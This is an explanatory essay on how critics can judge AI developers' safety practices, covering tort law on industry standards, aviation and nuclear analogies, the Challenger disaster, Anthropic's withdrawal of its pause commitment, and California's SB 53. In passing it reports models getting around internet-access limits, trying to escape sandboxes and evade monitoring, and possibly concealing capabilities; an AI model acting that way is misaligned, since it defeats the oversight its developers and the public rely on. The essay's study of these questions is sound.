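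AI developers make decisions of both kinds. Few outsiders have the judgement to decide whether a test result means that a model could really help someone make a pathogen, or how strict to make a filter when one that stops attackers may also stop people defending their networks. Critics should be slow to call a developer negligent over such questions if a competent body of researchers would have decided the same way and can explain why. But whether to hire enough testers, or to wait for their results, is mainly a matter of money and time. Here developers resemble the tug owners, because they save both by cutting corners while people outside the company bear much of the risk.

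Expert opinion deserves less weight in AI than in medicine, even on technical questions. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for a few companies, and they have an interest in believing that current precautions are enough.

Expertise matters least in decisions about what to disclose. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British courts have not let medical custom determine what a patient should be told about a treatment's risks, because accepting or refusing a risk is the patient's choice. This suggests that AI developers' usual practice should not determine how much they publish, although the comparison is imperfect because nobody asks the public to consent to a model's release.

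### How courts treat industry standards

Courts have decided few AI cases, so Hurwitz and Lu looked at how judges had treated standards for older technologies. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" in connection with liability, and collected 107 cases that discussed the issue, involving ladders, forklifts, power lines, cars and other equipment. They summarised the cases, had ChatGPT look for further patterns and draft two parts of the article, then revised the draft. The sample contains only reported decisions, and Hurwitz and Lu present it as a guide to the questions courts ask, not as a basis for statistics.

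In these cases, meeting a standard almost never protected a defendant by itself, and missing one was rarely enough to make it liable. A federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international engineering standards as one factor among several, but would not tell them that any violation was automatically a breach of duty. A Texas statute presumed that carmakers who met federal safety standards were not liable, but people suing Toyota could rebut that presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. The exceptions came mostly from legislatures, such as Michigan's, which once gave the makers of federally approved drugs an almost complete defence.

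The outcome often depended on what one side wanted the standard to prove. The Supreme Court of Mississippi refused to infer from an electrical standard published in 1975 what the industry had known in 1974. But a federal appeals court let plaintiffs use a standard adopted after the manufacturer had built the machine, because they wanted to show only that a safer design had been feasible. Similarly, if AI developers adopt a new safeguard in 2027, critics may cite it as evidence that the safeguard was possible in 2026. To blame a company for lacking it in 2026, they must also show that the company could have known it was needed.

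Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards the same way, as evidence that is seldom conclusive. They also point out that standards for railways and cars recorded what people had learned from years of accidents, while governments and companies are writing AI standards before most of that experience exists. A developer that meets AI standards therefore has a weaker defence than a carmaker that meets standards refined over decades. For the same reason, a critic proves less by showing that a developer has departed from AI standards.

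Courts sometimes make users of a poorly understood new technology pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of early aviation. Critics of AI developers now hold up the aviation industry as a model.

### Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and finance

If the whole AI industry may be lax, a critic needs a standard from outside it. Critics usually look to industries that have managed severe risks for decades and have had to specify how much risk is too much. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for no more than about one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Large banks separate the people who take risks from those who measure them, employ a chief risk officer, and have their internal auditors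 report to the board.

Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks against criteria drawn from practices like these. One criterion is that a developer should state its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The developer should then choose measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous and specify how well its safeguards must work once those signs appear. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

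Anthropic's framework came first, but its 34% was 20 points below the 54% that a company could reach by combining its peers' leading practices. Even 54% is far from full marks. Someone who praises Anthropic for leading the industry and someone who calls its framework inadequate can therefore both be right. (The totals depend on how Stelling and colleagues chose and weighted the criteria, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic takes a third of the necessary precautions.)

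The scores for the four parts of a framework show where a shortfall is hardest to excuse:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every leading practice found among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers can copy governance from other industries, whereas people are still working out how to analyse the risks of frontier models. The median score for appointing a senior risk executive was zero, though doing so requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These gaps resemble the missing radios because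 each precaution is available, at least one company already takes it, and it costs little compared with training a frontier model.

Developers have a better excuse for lacking proven safeguards against losing control of a model. Most frameworks offered only research plans for this, and no other industry has a solution that developers could adopt. However, that may not justify their decision to build the model without such safeguards.

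Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If each company promises only not to add much to the risk its rivals already create, then when one company relaxes its standards, the others have a reason to relax theirs.

### Robinson's case for nuclear-level care

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". *The Indian Express* reported that Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He argued that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not nearly careful enough and need safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

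Robinson objected above all to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", citing recent examples, including a model that got around limits on its internet access. Nuclear plants and busy airports have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. Robinson wanted AI companies to bring in safety experts from such industries. But Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he also thought it necessary to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, so his complaint was more about a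 culture of rushing from launch to launch than about any missing procedure.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. There is some support for this reply, as Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models while it strengthened their safeguards. But Robinson had accused OpenAI of discovering weaknesses by running into them, and a company that pauses for repairs after something has gone wrong may still be doing that.

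Robinson was well placed to describe how OpenAI works, but the comparison with reactors and airports needs a separate argument, because methods that work there may not make AI models safer.

### Can AI developers use the same methods?

Aviation became safe largely because people investigated crashes and fixed their causes. Regulators can require that catastrophic failures happen no more than once in a billion flight hours because manufacturers have long records of how often pumps and sensors fail, and can calculate how often several will fail together. Nobody has such records for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months. The danger also often comes from people looking for weaknesses, who don't cause failures at a steady rate as faulty pumps do.

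Redundancy is also harder to achieve in AI. Suppose one filter stops 90% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and a second filter also stops 90%. If the two fail independently, only one attempt in 100 gets past both. But if developers trained both filters on much the same data, a trick that gets past the first will often get past the second, and in the worst case one attempt in ten still succeeds. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators. Robinson's layers therefore help only if they fail for different reasons. Even without accident statistics, critics can ask a developer whether its layers do.

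Stelling and colleagues accept that older industries learned gradually from accidents, but doubt that AI developers can safely do the same. Some harms, such as those from an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global. Capabilities may improve before safeguards are ready, and a model might conceal what it can do. These are good reasons not to wait for accidents before demanding more care, but they also weaken the case for copying aviation. If people trust aviation's procedures because they grew out of crashes, that trust is not yet justified in a field that cannot learn that way. The threat of irreversible harm is a reason to be more careful, but it does not show which precautions will work.

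Nuclear power is a more useful precedent, because its engineers also had to judge risks without waiting for a series of meltdowns. In 1975 a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke possible accidents into chains of smaller failures, estimated how often each failure would occur, and combined these estimates to work out how likely the accidents were. Reviewers soon criticised the study for understating how uncertain its numbers were, but it had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when regulators worried mainly about large pipe breaks. In 1979 a combination of these two problems destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island.

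Developers can also learn from failures that do little harm. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have reported near misses to a confidential programme run by NASA since 1976. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of AI incidents, including attempts by models to evade monitoring or escape from test environments. Defenders of iterative deployment could reply to Robinson that the purpose of releasing models step by step is to meet small problems before large ones. That defence is reasonable if the problems stay small and the company becomes more careful after each one, but people can also conclude from a harmless failure that they were too careful before.

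### How NASA got used to a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years about trouble with the rings.

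Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. When erosion occurred again, it was within the range they had accepted. In 1985 the damage was worse than ever before, and after further analysis they accepted that as well. On the eve of Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in unusually cold weather, but their data did not prove that the rings would fail. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

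Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a warning sign as normal. After years of studying the documents, Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Vaughan also found that each step had seemed reasonable to the people who took it. Pressure to launch was so much a part of their work that it shaped what they thought reasonable.

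Repeated success made the shuttle's risk seem smaller than it was. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last. But even if every flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38% (0.96 to the power of 24). The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. NASA made the same mistake again, losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after getting used to pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft.

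Vaughan's account makes it harder to call such people reckless, but an outsider can still fault the organisation because nobody with authority looked at the whole record afresh. The account also undermines a common defence of AI companies, that their staff sincerely care about safety, since NASA's engineers cared too. Agreement among several developers about what is safe enough isn't much of a defence either, because they watch each other's releases and can get used to the same risks.

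But normalised deviance is much easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. Engineers accept anomalies all the time, and most turn out to be harmless. A critic who uses the phrase for every relaxed safeguard is only expressing disagreement. Asking why the developer relaxed the safeguard is more informative. If new experiments showed that it was unnecessary, the developer has learned something. If the only reason is that nothing has gone wrong yet, or that competitors have done the same, the developer is repeating NASA's mistake. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks became weaker between versions without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can hardly tell which of the two has happened.

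It also matters when a company decides what it will tolerate. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. That figure alone doesn't show whether a release should have been delayed. If a developer has set a limit in advance, anyone can compare the result with it, but a developer that sets the limit after seeing the result can come to accept almost any number, as NASA did with the O-rings.

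## Can a developer be condemned for abandoning its own commitments?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. A critic can judge the withdrawal by Anthropic's own standard, without relying on an industry norm or a comparison with nuclear power.

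### From a promise to pause to public goals

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. More capable models needed a higher level, and each level had its own safeguards against misuse and theft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the central passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

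Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise but added an exception about competitors. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because this would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists smaller changes made in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, when it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from the few employees who might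 be able to steal a model.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped its commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, along with its general promise to pause. It also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls. The strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop a leading state from stealing a model able to automate AI research, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them unilaterally. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

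Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy, and its promise not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must have outsiders review a report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and so much has been cut from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions.

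Anthropic also added some conditional promises to delay. If it has a model past that threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment. That delay will last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has the same structure. In the intervening versions, Anthropic redefined some thresholds, gave the trust that oversees the company the power to request outside reviews, and stated explicitly that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

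### The charge, premise by premise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made a promise, people relied on it, Anthropic benefited from their reliance, and Anthropic then withdrew the promise. The evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

To show that Anthropic made a promise, critics can cite the policy's text and what employees said about it. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum on AI safety, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus before the Sirens. Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger has since explained that he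 meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

Habryka replies that someone who can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that nobody can bind himself to himself alone, because "he that can bind can release". So either Anthropic never made a commitment, though it used the word, or its right to revise had some limit. The natural limit is that Anthropic could revise details, such as the choice of tests, but not the central condition that it would stop if it could not make its models safe.

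The evidence for reliance is thinner. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which they accepted that Anthropic would keep building models because it would stop once it could no longer do so safely. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who remembers employees justifying their work in 2022 by saying that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later by pointing to the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for version 3.0 inside Anthropic, has asked who made important plans based on which statements, and he has seen few specifics. His request is fair, and critics could meet it by naming, say, an engineer who took a job or a campaigner who dropped a demand because of the promise.

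Anthropic (2026) claims a different kind of influence. It writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the ideas behind those frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a rival or a legislator could copy the form of the policy without relying on Anthropic to pause.

Habryka argues that the promise to pause benefited employees by making it socially acceptable to work at a company in the AI race and getting critics to leave them alone, and that many of them became very rich. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, partly confirms this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He does not say that the promise was one of those practices,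 so his essay shows that a reputation for responsibility helped Anthropic to recruit, but not how much of that reputation came from the promise.

Everyone agrees that Anthropic withdrew the promise, but they disagree about whether that amounts to breaking it. Anthropic withdrew it before any model had required a pause, and Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change in advance. English law has treated such an announcement as a breach since 1853, when a court ruled that a courier hired for a tour starting in June could sue as soon as his employer cancelled in May. Cancelling early is still better than cancelling late, because the courier can look for other work. Likewise, people who had counted on Anthropic to pause could start campaigning for a law instead.

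### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the promise. He says he always thought of the first policy as a version to improve on, and that anyone inventing a new kind of risk management should expect fundamental changes. He had earlier written about "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if its models gain certain abilities, and had suggested an escape clause for cases where a less scrupulous rival was close to building more capable models. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent. He objects that other employees told him the policy might change as Anthropic learned more, but never told him that it depended on what rivals did.

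Karnofsky's second argument is that rigid commitments distort safety work. Anthropic's testing schedule is a good example. The company's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had broken this rule by finishing a round three days late, because its staff were improving the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months, having found that the shorter one made teams prioritise frequent tests over good ones.

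Thresholds caused more trouble than deadlines. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove them dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. The threshold for automated AI research has been just as hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

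These examples justify changing tests, deadlines and definitions. But a company could change all of these and still promise to stop when it cannot make a strong case that its models are safe. Anthropic makes such a promise in version 3.4 for when it has a clear lead. So the difficulty of setting thresholds cannot be the whole reason for dropping the general promise.

Karnofsky's point about incentives is harder to answer. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company's work, the people interpreting the tests have a strong reason to find that it has not. Anthropic acknowledges a similar temptation, writing that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that it would easily comply with them, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Any rule whose consequences an organisation wants to avoid creates this problem, but the organisation can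 reduce it by having someone with less at stake interpret the results.

Karnofsky wants people to judge the new policy on its merits. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and writes that essentially nobody thinks Anthropic should keep its old commitments purely because it made them. The merits depend heavily on whether a pause by one company would achieve anything while its rivals carried on. But even settling that question would not show whether Anthropic had treated people fairly when it made the promise. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast and would pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

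### Three possible faults

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to sort out what Anthropic may have done wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he explains promises by the assurance they give. Suppose you want to be sure I will do something. I know this and lead you to expect it, in order to assure you, and we both understand what I am doing. Then I must do it, unless you release me or I have some special justification. I need not have used the word "promise". You also need not have lost anything by believing me, because you wanted the matter settled.

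Scanlon also describes weaker duties that hold even when nobody has promised anything. People must take care not to lead others into false expectations that could cause them serious loss. If they have done so, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough. But a warning does not discharge a promise. If I have promised to drive you to the airport, I can't free myself by calling the night before to say I won't.

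An older account, which goes back to David Hume and was developed by John Rawls, treats promising as a social practice. Someone who breaks a promise takes advantage of a practice that other people keep going by honouring theirs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another, which would hurt even companies that keep their word. The social-practice account explains this part of his complaint, which Scanlon's account leaves out.

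The first possible fault is promising what one cannot deliver. Anthropic now says that the safeguards it planned for the most capable models might be impossible without help from others. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also says it recognised this problem from the start and hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time it mattered. But it had promised to build the safeguards or stop, and it could always have stopped, so being unable to build them would not excuse breaking the promise. Anthropic's mistake in 2023 was to make a promise that was sensible only if governments acted, without including that condition.

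The second is breaking the promise. Anthropic's excuse is that circumstances changed, since Washington turned towards competitiveness and growth and away from safety rules. A change of circumstances excuses more when nobody could have seen it coming, and several critics had predicted that competition would wear such promises down. The excuse was also early. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed on, had not yet arisen. Version 2 already had an exception for a rival that crossed a threshold without safeguards, and version 3 contains a promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead. The rewrite therefore makes the most difference in a close race, in which Anthropic might reach a dangerous capability shortly before anyone else. (Mowshowitz overstates his case when he writes that Anthropic now has no commitments, only statements of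 intent.)

A dispute over job security shows how far a right to revise a commitment can go. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other jobs if theirs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 to compete more flexibly, and sixty former managers sued. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 2000 that an employer may end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits employees have already earned. By this test, Anthropic had some right to change its policy after two and a half years. But it gave poor notice, because version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, although no pause was imminent.

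The third ground is misleading people about how firm the commitment was. The case against Anthropic is strongest here because it does not depend on whether the policy counted as a promise. Hubinger publicly dismissed a critic who doubted that Anthropic had bound itself. Habryka's account of private conversations rests on his memory, but it is consistent with Hubinger's comment and Karnofsky's admission. Anthropic also had reason to be careful. According to Mowshowitz, many people had already believed that it would never push the frontier of AI capabilities, and when its models reached the frontier, they heard that it had never promised this. A company that has been misunderstood this way should expect people to think its next policy is more binding than it is, and should tell them plainly what it is not promising.

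Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, was not among those misled. He wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. On Scanlon's account, it is doubtful that Anthropic wronged him, since the company never gave him any assurance. He can still criticise the company on behalf of people who believed it.

### Right to drop it, and still answerable

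Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do, that dropping it was right, and that Anthropic should still be accountable for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks it would be odd to do so only because of a document it should never have published.

The moral philosopher W. D. Ross described the same structure, which may look contradictory, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Someone may be right to break a promise in order to relieve another person's distress, but the duty to keep it remains, and they should feel some compunction and make it up to the person they let down. If a doctor misses a friend's wedding to treat an emergency, most people would think she made the right choice and still expect her to apologise.

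For Anthropic, answering for the change would mean saying openly that it had broken a commitment, explaining why, and replacing the assurance it took away with another. It has done part of this by publishing its reasons, including an account of what had not worked, and by issuing Risk Reports that give outsiders information they did not have before. But in its announcement, Anthropic presents the rewrite as the latest revision of a "living document" and never describes it as breaking a promise, although Karnofsky's admission goes further than the company's.

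Anthropic's defenders sometimes answer with its record elsewhere. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among his reasons for doubting the company, and Amodei replied with a list of his own. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei's list included strict filters on biology, the delay of a model called Mythos and support for California's AI safety law. These choices required sacrifices and are a good reason to trust Anthropic's intentions. But they do not make amends to people who relied on the promise to pause, just as the doctor's generosity to her other friends would not excuse her from apologising to the bride.

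On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Under version 3.4 of the new policy, passing the threshold leads to plans for better monitoring and security, and to outside review, but not automatically to a pause. Nobody can say whether the old policy would have required a pause, because Anthropic has redefined the threshold several times since.

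Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its work on alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the spring Mowshowitz had pledged to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is costly by Amodei's account, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it is extended. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when nothing obliges it to. It does not replace the assurance that Anthropic's promise gave, because Anthropic alone decides when to stop and restart,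 and nobody outside the company can count on it to do the same next time.

### Does this standard punish the companies that promise?

Anthropic can be accused of abandoning its 2023 policy only because it published one. Suppose one developer, Alder, promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, then withdraws the promise after two years, while another, Birch, never promises anything. Both now build models on the same terms, but only Alder is accused of bad faith. Yet Alder may have done more good, because its promise could have made it work harder in the meantime. Anthropic says its own policy had this effect, leading it to develop better filters against biological weapons in order to comply. If critics attack only developers like Alder, other companies will learn not to make promises.

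Part of the answer is that a broken promise is only one possible ground for criticism. Birch has not broken its word, but a critic can still find its safeguards inadequate by comparison with its rivals' practice or the standard of reasonable care. The charge against Alder also doesn't imply that Birch is safer, but readers may easily conclude that it does, so a critic who condemns Alder ought to mention that Birch offered even less.

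Promises are also useful only if breaking them has consequences for the developer. If a developer could promise to pause, gain goodwill and then withdraw the promise without penalty, every developer would make the same promise and the public would learn nothing from it. The prospect of criticism deters companies from making promises they do not mean to keep, which makes the remaining promises more believable. Mowshowitz thinks it was very good for safety that Anthropic treated breaking its commitments as having serious consequences, and regrets that it no longer does.

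A weakness of this reply is that fear of criticism may also deter companies from making a promise they sincerely intend to keep but cannot be sure they will be able to. Critics can limit this effect by blaming a company less if it stated its conditions at the start, gave early notice of a change and owned up to it, and by reserving their harshest words for companies that break promises in secret. Mowshowitz advises developers to say when a commitment depends on what others do. Anthropic now does this by separating what it will do alone from what it would do if its competitors did the same.

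A company that sets a goal instead of making a promise is harder to accuse of breaking its word, but critics can still check whether it reached the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target date. It had aimed to match everything that outside participants in its bug bounty programme could find. Anthropic has also committed to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. However, a company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones, so meeting them proves less than keeping a promise that turned out to be hard to keep.

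Developers are also less free to say nothing than they were in 2023, since several laws now require large developers to publish a framework. Many developers, including Anthropic, are also bound by the Seoul commitments not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic could not free itself from that promise by rewriting its own policy, because it made the promise to governments and alongside other companies. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, and Anthropic could try to base its thresholds on how much risk its models add to the risk its rivals already create.

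## When does the law supply the standard?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that broke its own framework previously risked only its reputation, but it can now also be fined. If a company asks why the standard applies to it, a critic can cite the law, although the law leaves companies to write most of the rules themselves.

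### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

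The act deals only with catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

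A large developer first writes a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including its thresholds, its safeguards, outside testing and the risks of models it uses only internally. The act does not set any threshold or specify how well a safeguard must work, but the developer must comply with its framework after publishing it.

When it releases a new frontier model, or earlier, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. If this rule had applied to Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI's six-week delay would have violated it, and critics would not have needed to appeal to industry norms. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

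A developer may change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of making it, but need not list what it changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of material changes, a reader of that account could not have learned that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu concludes that the law should require a list of changes as well as a justification.

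Only the state's Attorney General can sue under these rules, for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Suppose Alder announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and later tests show that it can. Alder has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief based on one hurried afternoon of testing would not be enough. The first rule would not cover a false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice, because bad advice to one patient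 is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

### Europe and New York

The European Union requires more. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

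The Code's first commitment, quoted in METR (2025), is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines this term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer could comply with SB 53 by accurately describing weak safeguards and following that description, but under the Code it would also have to show that its safeguards were close to the best available. The AI Office has a good deal of discretion in judging this, and the public may find it hard to check how the office uses that discretion, because developers send it their full reports and have to publish summaries at most. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

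New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $3 million for a second violation. Until the act takes effect, a critic can cite it as a sign of how the law is developing, but cannot accuse a developer of breaking it.

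### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model could not (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

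In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also describes risk tiers from one to three. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without assigning them tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirms that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention the tiers.

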